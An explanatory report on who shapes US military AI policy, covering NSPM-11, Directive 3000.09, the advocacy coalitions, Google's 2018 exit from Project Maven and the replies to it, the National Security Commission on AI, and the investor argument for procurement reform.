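# The Political and Intellectual Coalitions That Shape United States Military AI Policy

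## Who decides United States military AI policy, and which groups try to influence it

United States military AI policy is the set of rules, contracts, budgets and laws that govern how the armed forces buy and use artificial intelligence. The uses include software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, language models that help staff officers sort intelligence and draw up target lists, and drones that can find and strike a target on their own. Most of the underlying technology now comes from commercial companies. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, dates this shift to 2017, when the Pentagon set up Project Maven to speed its use of machine learning. The group believes that reliance on commercial models has since given technology companies "a seat at the high table".

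That reliance also gives investors, engineers, campaigners and politicians a reason to care. They argue over which military uses of AI are acceptable, and at least as much over who should decide: the Pentagon, the company that built the model, Congress or a judge.

### Where policy comes from

Most military AI policy starts as a document that someone in the executive branch signs. A Pentagon directive is a standing rule for the whole department, a strategy memo sets priorities and deadlines, and a presidential memorandum outranks both. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, cancelled the Biden administration's equivalent memorandum, and gave officials 90 or 120 days for most of the follow-up work. The executive branch can make and undo this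 kind of policy quickly. Under NSPM-11's closing provisions, nobody can go to court to enforce it against the government.

Contract terms are a less visible way to set policy. Under the same memorandum, agencies must make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026), Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, said there was "no other interpretation" than that these terms came out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The dispute became public in February, and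 the memorandum followed within four months.

Appointments matter because appointees carry out the policy documents. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the services' scattered drone work, and put Owen West in charge of building it. West is a Marine Corps veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but in a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), West and his deputy wrote that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no legislation. The Belfer Center group noted that the Army has also brought senior executives from Meta,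 OpenAI and Palantir into a unit called Detachment 201.

Congress acts mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Legislators who want a rule on military AI try to attach it to this bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons into its draft of the 2027 bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The committee's draft is not binding, but any provision that becomes law would bind the Pentagon under every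 president until Congress changed it.

Judges rule only when someone sues, and they decide whether officials followed the Constitution and the statutes, not whether the policy is wise. Anthropic brought two such cases in 2026 after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets the department bar a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the department. Shanahan told Freedberg that NSPM-11 came too late to affect a ruling, because a ruling has to rest on the facts at the time of the suit, but that it could give the administration a "do-over" if it lost. So a company can win in court and still face a better-drafted version of the same policy.

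### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who held the same post under President Biden, approved the current one in January 2023.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon may strike only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with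 the under secretary for acquisition. Developers must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must have good grounds for confidence that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise break off or ask the operator for further input. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences against sudden or massed attack, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches. The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not a weapon. It also does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown its own armed drones, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) pointed out.

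The gap for systems that are not weapons matters far more now than it did in 2012. A program that proposes targets to an officer probably falls into that gap. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, found it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation would fall. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Defining Autonomy* for treating the whole software-run "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

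Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who ran the 2023 revision of the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it prohibits no particular weapon. The revision took the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) the following month saw a clearer procedure and no major new limits. Nor does the directive require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written by the think tank CSIS before the revision, noted that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said in June 2026 that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which mainly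 sets out a procedure for approving weapons that choose their own targets.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said at the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. This makes some sense, since a crew with seconds to stop a salvo of missiles cannot deliberate the way a drone team watching one road all afternoon can.

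But this looseness, which extends to the directive's other terms, makes it unclear which weapons require senior review. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the drones arrive. If hunting the tanks one by one still counts as attacking the "specific target group" the operator picked, the weapon is semi-autonomous and doesn't require review by a senior official.

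Outsiders cannot check how officials settle such questions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported a spokesperson's statement that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming". Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic had asked for open reviews, sparing use of waivers, a national law and a treaty. The standard's vagueness is easier to defend than the secrecy, because a flexible standard can work if outsiders can see how officials apply it.

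In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace in a letter to the Pentagon (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an accident with a hastily fielded weapon could make the United States lose access to foreign bases and airspace. Horowitz, who had left government by then, was less worried, and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on weapons that work. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the public rule, though officials may have revised it without releasing the new text.

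### The groups

Techno-optimists believe that technological growth is the main source of human progress and that slowing it does harm. Marc Andreessen wrote their best-known manifesto in 2023, and his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in defence companies under the label "American Dynamism". Founders such as Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril share much of this outlook, and their companies sell to the Pentagon.

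Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, want AI development to go as fast as possible. The movement began online in 2022. Its members mostly oppose regulators and people who warn of catastrophe, and they have no settled programme for the armed forces. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded with defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which would speed up technologies that protect people and avoid those that favour attack or concentrate power.

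China hawks judge AI policy mainly by how it affects competition with China. They are common among the officers, officials, think-tank analysts and committee members who make up the national security establishment, and they belong to both parties. Nearly everyone in that establishment accepts a milder form of this reasoning. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, for example, told NOTUS that any discussion of AI rules has to consider what adversaries are doing.

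The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, companies and campaigners whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. Much of its early money and many of its people came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The AI safety community is divided over military work. Anthropic grew out of this community, and Freedberg noted that its model Claude was the first commercial language model cleared for classified networks.

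Technology workers have campaigned against their own employers' military contracts since 2018 through petitions, resignations and threats to resign. Peace and disarmament groups, such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, mostly want a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Civil liberties groups, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), worry most about surveillance of people inside the United States and the government using its power without a warrant or review by a judge.

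The populist right, whose most prominent voices on AI are Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley, distrusts the large technology companies and fears that AI will eliminate jobs. It belongs to the same party as the techno-optimist investors, but the two groups often agree on little about AI.

These groups are loose tendencies that overlap. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay from 2023, sorted the wider AI debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". One of its examples, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, fits two of the groups above because he warned lawmakers about China while investing in national security. The essay suggests that some people who talk this way have genuine security concerns and that others want money. A person's investments are a matter of record, but they usually don't show which motive drives that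 person.

A single scale from "pro-AI" to "anti-AI" predicts little here. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, and EPIC, a privacy group, both press for tighter rules on AI, but they responded to NSPM-11 in opposite ways. Rocco's statement for the first group, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed updated military policies and more technical talent in government. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. People who want strict rules for AI companies may still want the army to have good AI, or they may fear what the government would do with it.

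### Four positions on supply

The groups disagree about whether AI developers should supply the military and on what terms, and four positions recur.

| Position | What it means | Who draws the line |
|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal | The developer refuses to supply the military | The developer |
| Conditional supply | The developer sells under contract terms that forbid named uses | The developer and the Pentagon, by negotiation |
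| Supply for any lawful use | The developer sells and adds no limits of its own | Existing law and the Pentagon's own policy |
| Limits set by Congress | A statute restricts certain uses, whoever the supplier is | Congress |

The standard objection to a supplier's withdrawal is that a less careful one will take the contract and little will change. The strength of this replacement argument depends on how many capable suppliers there are and whether the one that leaves takes anything scarce with it.

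A developer that supplies the military with conditions on use keeps a say only as long as the military accepts those conditions. Anthropic set such conditions, and early in 2026 it refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon wanted "any lawful use", the term that Hegseth had told the department on 9 January to require of its AI vendors.

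The democratic argument for "any lawful use" is that elected officials and the laws they pass should bind the military, rather than a vendor's terms of service. Its weakness is that there is little law specific to military AI. The law of war applies to every weapon, but the most detailed American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can change.

Limits set by Congress are compatible with any of the other three. Horowitz, who is not worried about the Pentagon revising its own directive, also told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" by passing a law to keep humans central to decisions on the use of force. Such a law would narrow what "any lawful use" permits for every supplier, including those that never asked for a condition.

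## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 and the response to it

In June 2018, after thousands of employees had objected, Google told its staff that it would not renew its Pentagon contract for Project Maven. In later disputes, campaigners have cited the decision as proof that workers can stop a company's military work, while defence investors have described it as the moment Silicon Valley abandoned the armed forces. Others point out that the project continued without Google.

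### What Project Maven did

Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created the project in April 2017 with a two-page memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Work told the new team to field software that would review some of this video for the campaign against Islamic State, and to do so in 90-day "sprints".

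The team relied on computer vision. People label the vehicles and other objects in a large set of images, and an algorithm learns from those examples and then marks similar objects in new footage for an analyst to check. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, described the plan in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The software would start with 38 classes of object, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said that the Pentagon could build such a system only with commercial partners, and that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

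*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that the team got its algorithms to Somalia by the end of 2017, but the special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong.

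### How Google's part became known

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 after what one of its sales executives called a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights", according to internal emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). The contract ran through a reseller, ECS Federal, and barred press releases unless both sides agreed. In the same emails, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist of Google Cloud, worried about what would happen if the media decided that Google was secretly building AI weapons.

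Word of Google's work on Project Maven spread on an internal mailing list in late February 2018. Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, first reported it publicly in March. Google told them that it was supplying open-source tools from TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, to recognise objects in unclassified footage. The company said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

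Google played down its role. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. According to the leaked emails, Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, and spending on the programme was expected to reach $250 million a year. Google also did much more than let the Pentagon download free software. According to an internal timeline, its engineers visited drone analysts at an Air Force base and worked with the military to refine the product, including its user interface.

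### The employees' case

The employees' letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, became public on 4 April 2018 with about 3,100 signatures. By early June it had more than 4,000, out of roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet. In the letter, which Global News printed in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, the employees demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately and publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

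Greene had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that the military, once it had the software, could easily use it to help with those tasks. They wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology to others. They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and make it harder to hire, and that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation made the work no less risky for Google, whose history and reach into billions of lives set it apart.

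The employees were arguing about what Google should be responsible for. They did not claim that its exit would stop drone strikes, or even slow Maven down, so showing that another company would do the work does not refute their argument. But anyone who cares mainly about the people at risk from drone strikes needs a further reason to think that leaving helps.

Their prediction about reuse was largely right. Kraus reports that in 2020 an Army corps began testing the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project, for targeting. General Chris Donahue, who later commanded that corps, agreed that Maven was a weapons system. American forces have since used it in the 2026 war with Iran.

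About a dozen employees had resigned by mid-May, according to Gizmodo (2018). Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, and some wanted no military work at all. Others had lost patience with executives who they thought had become less open and less willing to listen. Google's spokesman played down the letter by saying that most people had signed before the company could explain the project, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, but hundreds more signed after the explanation.

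The protest soon spread beyond Google. The Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, started a petition asking Google, Amazon and IBM to refuse Pentagon work. More than 90 academics signed an open letter calling on Google to leave Maven and support a treaty against autonomous weapons, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who helped write the letter, had testified on such weapons at the United Nations. Technology workers and disarmament scholars now both wanted Google to leave Maven, though only the scholars had a treaty as their main goal.

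### Google's decision and its AI principles

On 1 June Greene told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" when the contract ran out in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018). She said that the backlash had been bad for the company, and that Google had pursued the deal when it was actively seeking military work, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Greene gave these business reasons but did not concede that the work was wrong.

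A week later Google published its AI principles, which named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm", with an exception where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- Weapons, and any technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- Surveillance tools that go against "internationally accepted norms" in how they collect or use information
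- "Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

The company said in the same document that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The employees had asked Google not to build warfare technology of any kind. Google's principles came closer to a policy of conditional supply, under which Google set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. It is not clear that the principles would have ruled out Maven. Google could have argued that the main purpose of software that labels trucks for an analyst is to save the analyst time, and the phrase "internationally accepted norms" could permit a wide range of surveillance.

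In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said that the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some government certifications. Tech Inquiry, a group that studies government contracts, doubted that principle had much to do with the decision, because Amazon or Microsoft was almost certain to win. Both explanations fit the facts, and the missing certifications alone would have seriously weakened Google's bid.

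Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025 and has since returned to military work, agreeing to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

### The replies

Bob Work, who had left the Pentagon in 2017, was "alarmed". He said his team had chosen to start with drone video as the "absolute least objectionable thing", in remarks quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*. He granted that the analysis "might end up with us taking a shot", but told an audience in June 2018 that it might also save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians, according to Breaking Defense (2018). He argued that the employees had created a "moral hazard" for themselves by refusing to help.

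Work used the figure of 500 as an illustration, not an estimate. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people who say such software will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks one way is obvious, since software can spot civilians whom a tired analyst would miss. But faster targeting can also lead commanders to order more strikes, and Kraus considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear.

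In November 2019, Jack Shanahan, the general who directed Maven, blamed secrecy on both sides for letting "wild stories" take hold, according to FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven was a 'little bit of a canary'*. He insisted that Maven was not a weapons project and said that Google's team had delivered products the Pentagon was very pleased with. He was relieved that the break had come in peacetime and not on the verge of a conflict.

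Google's competitors said publicly that they would keep working with the military. In October 2018 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told a technology conference that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote the same month that the people who defend the country should have its best technology. He added that a company that left the market would lose its chance to shape the debate over how the military uses AI. He also offered to help objecting employees move to other projects.

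Smith's case for staying depends on whether a supplier gains influence and uses it openly. Microsoft's own part in Maven gives some reason to doubt the openness. The employees' letter had mentioned Microsoft's role in 2018, but the subcontracts and their value became public only when Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who founded Tech Inquiry, went through procurement records.

The most damaging criticism concerned China. Google had opened an AI research centre in Beijing and was working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for the Chinese market. At a Senate hearing in March 2019, acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan (not General Jack Shanahan of Project Maven) criticized Google's "support to China and their lack of support for the Department of Defense" (Doubleday 2019, *Acting SECDEF rebukes Google's 'lack of support' for DOD*). General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint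 Chiefs of Staff, said the Chinese military benefited when American companies worked in China, and that "indirect" might be too weak a word for the benefit. President Trump then tweeted that Google was helping China's military but not America's (IEEE Spectrum, *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*).

This criticism has some force as a charge of inconsistency against Google's management, since a company that turns down one government's military on ethical grounds invites questions when it builds a censorship tool, Dragonfly, for another government. The charge is weaker against Google's employees, about 1,400 of whom signed a letter objecting to Dragonfly in August 2018. It also doesn't settle whether Maven was acceptable. Doing research in a country whose army may later exploit the results is different from building a custom product for an army, though China hawks think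 the Chinese state's power over companies makes that difference small.

Some observers thought the dispute drew attention away from the Pentagon's bureaucracy. Breaking Defense wrote at the time that bureaucracy, not ethics, was the main barrier between technology companies and the Pentagon. Bowne (2023) later reached a similar view in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, after surveying and interviewing decision-makers at AI companies. These decision-makers mostly found the Pentagon an attractive customer, but its contracting rules were among the biggest obstacles.

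### Who took over the work

Project Maven continued after Google's contract ended. According to Kraus, the team kept using Google's algorithms, with another company maintaining them. That arrangement lasted until early 2020, when Apple bought the company and stopped its Maven work. Google also stayed partly involved. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that the new contractor would run some of the work on ordinary Google Cloud servers.

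Google seems to have been one of several Maven suppliers, and the others expanded their roles. Many accounts instead name Palantir, the data-analysis company co-founded by Peter Thiel, as Google's replacement. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Palantir stepped in shortly after Google left and has remained the project's main industry partner. But Palantir was already working on a display platform for Maven in 2018, while Google was still under contract, and Amazon's cloud business had some Maven work as early as September 2017. Poulson found subcontracts worth $30 million for Microsoft, starting in 2019, and $20 million for Amazon, starting in 2020, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*. The subcontracts did not mention Maven, and he linked them to it through the larger ECS Federal deals they belonged to. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon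 certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, therefore questions the idea that Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril "took over" from Google.

Google's withdrawal was the first real test of the replacement argument. An early version had appeared during the protest, when Gizmodo pointed out that the military could keep using Google's open-source software whatever the company decided.

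The case supports the argument that one company's refusal could not deny the Pentagon software that recognises objects such as trucks, since several companies had competed for the contract in 2017. It is weaker evidence that Google's exit changed little. After an American drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if the project's work on drone cameras "had not been delayed", and blamed Google's resistance. That claim is speculative, and Maven played no part in the strike. But if Google's exit did cause a serious delay, it mattered, and critics of the protest cannot easily claim both that it led to deaths and that it made no difference.

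Outsiders can hardly measure any delay, because Maven's budget is classified and, as Kraus notes, the Pentagon has exempted the project from freedom-of-information requests since soon after the controversy. Nobody can say whether Google's replacements were less careful, because that would require comparing how each company tested its software and what it refused to build, and the contracts are also mostly secret.

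The Tech Workers Coalition had asked for a joint refusal, but none took place because Amazon and Microsoft kept selling to the military. A joint refusal, or the withdrawal of a company whose product few others could match, might have had a different result than Google's withdrawal did.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress soon gave the people who wanted closer ties between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon an official body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. It created the commission in the 2019 defence bill, which became law in August 2018. Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill for such a commission in March, before the employees' letter became public, so it was not simply an answer to the protest. But its chairman, Eric Schmidt, and vice chairman, Bob Work, had both been close to Maven from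 the start. Schmidt had led Alphabet's board until a few months earlier. He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group whose members had played an "advisory role" on Maven, according to Conger and Cameron.

The other 13 commissioners included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Their companies stood to gain from the spending the commissioners later recommended, though that does not show that the commissioners disbelieved their own warnings. EPIC, the privacy group, sued the commission for closing its meetings and withholding documents, and a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow open-records and open-meetings laws.

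The commission also gave Google a public opportunity to repair its relations with the military. Walker appeared beside General Shanahan at the November 2019 event that accompanied the commission's interim report. He said that leaving Maven had been a decision about "a discrete contract" while Google worked out its principles, not a broader statement about working with the military.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in its final report, in March 2021, that the United States risked falling behind its rivals and the Pentagon was far slower than commercial companies to adopt AI. It wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It asked for $32 billion a year in non-defence AI research by 2026, a White House council on technology competition, a national academy to train digital staff for government, subsidies for American chip factories, and tighter limits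 on the chipmaking equipment that China could buy.

The commissioners opposed a treaty ban on autonomous weapons because they thought such weapons could comply with the law of war if militaries tested them properly and a human commander or operator authorised their use. They thought the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure this. They also saw no agreed definition of what a treaty would ban and no reliable way to check compliance, and they expected Russia and China to break any promises. At a public session that January, Work went further, saying that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than people and that there was therefore a moral imperative at least to find out. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots answered that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia would only encourage an arms race.

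The difficulty of verification is the strongest of these reasons. A software update could turn a drone that asks permission into one that does not, and an inspector would see no change. The objection about definitions is weaker, because the Pentagon had been using its own definition since 2012, even though it left borderline cases unclear. The prediction about Russia and China may well be right, but supporters of a treaty reply that the ban on landmines changed the behaviour of many armies even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. The commissioners did support some limits. They urged the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to seek the same commitment from Russia and China, and to develop technology for verifying future agreements.

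Some of the commission's advice became law before it finished its work. The 2021 defence bill made the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's main AI office, report directly to the deputy secretary. It also set up a task force to plan shared computing power for researchers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 put about $52 billion into semiconductors, and the Biden administration restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China that October, though both measures had many other backers. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress never came near the $32 billion a year the commission proposed for research and did not create the academy it recommended. The United States continued to oppose a treaty ban on autonomous weapons.

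The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then founded and funded a private non-profit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue its work, and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became the project's head. The project publishes proposals on AI and competition with China and holds large conferences for officials, executives and officers. After one of these in May 2023, under a Democratic president, Poulson, a critic of military AI, concluded that people at the top of American national security agreed about military AI more than press coverage suggested. The judge had required the commission to open its records to the public, but the project is a private body and does not have to.

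## The case for a Pentagon supplied by technology start-ups

Google's exit from Maven also gave its opponents a cause. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), recalled it as "kind of a watershed moment where people had to take sides" in *Why Silicon Valley turned against defense (and how we're fixing it)*, a 2025 conversation among the firm's partners. By then, these investors and executives at Palantir had worked out a programme for American defence that went well beyond persuading engineers to drop their objections.

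Broadly, they argue that the United States needs better technology, and more of it, to deter China. In their view, the Pentagon buys weapons by central planning, which fails in defence as it does elsewhere. They also believe that engineers have a duty to help their country, and that rivals gain when engineers refuse. They conclude that the Pentagon should buy from young commercial companies on commercial terms, and that those companies should be willing to sell.

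### The texts

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wrote mostly about economic growth. He argued that technology is the only source of growth without a limit, that markets direct it better than any planner, and that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". He wrote little about defence, and at one point praised markets for diverting people "who otherwise would raise armies and start religions" into peaceful work. Drezner, in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, counted one paragraph on international relations in about 5,000 words, and thought much of the manifesto was true but not new. In that paragraph, Andreessen claimed that military strength comes from technological strength and that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals, but he did not say what the Pentagon should buy or how.

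His firm's defence investors filled in the details. Katherine Boyle warned in 2021 that start-ups would give up on defence unless the Pentagon changed how it buys. Russia's invasion of Ukraine a few months later, she said, showed that defence technology was no longer something to debate in theory. *How to Win the Fight for America* (Boyle, 2023) presented American Dynamism as an investment strategy, a bet on companies that support the national interest and can grow very large very quickly. In *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform*, Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025) launched a campaign for five changes to that year's defence bill.

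Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, supplied the moral argument. In their 2025 book, *The Technological Republic*, they accused Silicon Valley of wasting its talent on shopping sites and photo-sharing apps while the country's defences aged. In April 2026 Palantir summarised the book in 22 points in a post on X, *The Technological Republic, in brief* (2026), which drew 32 million views, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Palantir also called some cultures "regressive and harmful" in the post, and critics cited in DW's *Palantir* (2026) saw "techno-fascism" in it. Readers who reject those passages still have to answer the argument about weapons, which doesn't depend on them.

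### Better technology and deterrence

Ulevitch and colleagues write that "production is deterrence" and warn that the United States would run out of some key munitions within a week in a war against an equal power. CSIS had published a similar estimate in 2023 for long-range missiles in a war over Taiwan. Boyle told her fellow partners that a thousand-dollar drone can now destroy a system worth hundreds of millions, and she wants cheap weapons that an army can afford to lose. She also worries that supplying drone parts to both sides in Ukraine has given Chinese manufacturers years of practice that American ones have missed.

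The shortage is real, but it is mainly an argument for factories, because better software does not make rocket motors or explosives. David Ulevitch, who leads the American Dynamism team, partly accepts this. In the partners' conversation he traced the motors in an Anduril product to China, then turned to minerals, batteries and power stations, all of which he now sees as places to invest.

Palantir makes the bolder claim that the atomic age is ending and "a new era of deterrence built on A.I." is about to begin. This is much harder to support. Nuclear weapons deter because every government knows what they would do to its cities, but nobody knows how a swarm of autonomous drones would perform against an enemy who had spent two years preparing for it. A rival might therefore dismiss the threat, or might overrate it and strike first.

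A technological lead also hasn't always brought victory. The United States left Vietnam and Afghanistan to opponents with far worse equipment. Andreessen could reply that those were wars for control of a population, and that stopping an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait would depend much more on numbers of missiles and drones. That seems right, but it limits his claim to one kind of war, when he made it about national strength in general.

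### Procurement as central planning

Andreessen takes his case against planning from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the information an economy runs on is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers and that no central office can collect it. Andreessen also points out that Stalin invented the five-year plan, and Horowitz advises betting against any company that has one. Ulevitch and colleagues apply the case against planning to the Pentagon. They describe a "Soviet-style" system with five-year plans and more than 5,000 pages of regulations, which they say took away the profit motive, rewarded officials over inventors and drove companies out of the defence business.

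The complaint about speed is well founded. Ukraine's forces adapt their drones in days or weeks, while an American programme can take a decade to go from a written requirement to a delivered weapon, long enough for its software to become outdated. Officers, legislators of both parties and several official panels were complaining about this long before venture capitalists were.

Hayek's argument fits the Pentagon less well than it fits a consumer market, though. The Pentagon is the only customer in the country that can lawfully buy a cruise missile, so there are no other buyers whose choices reveal what one is worth. An official has to decide what the country needs, and Congress has to vote the money. Reform can give that official more sellers to choose from and let them change their mind sooner, but it cannot create more buyers. The lack of a normal market is also why some of the regulations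 exist. Congress began requiring contractors to disclose their costs in 1962, for example, because the government had been overpaying suppliers that faced no competition.

The investors' historical examples also only partly support their case. Ulevitch and colleagues want to return to "an acquisition system that helped win WWII", but during that war a federal board allocated steel among factories and halted civilian car production. Ulevitch's favourite modern example, the Covid vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed, let companies compete to invent a vaccine, but it also depended on the government promising to buy hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccine would work. In both cases, the state seems to have done well by saying clearly what it wanted, paying generously and leaving the engineering to others.

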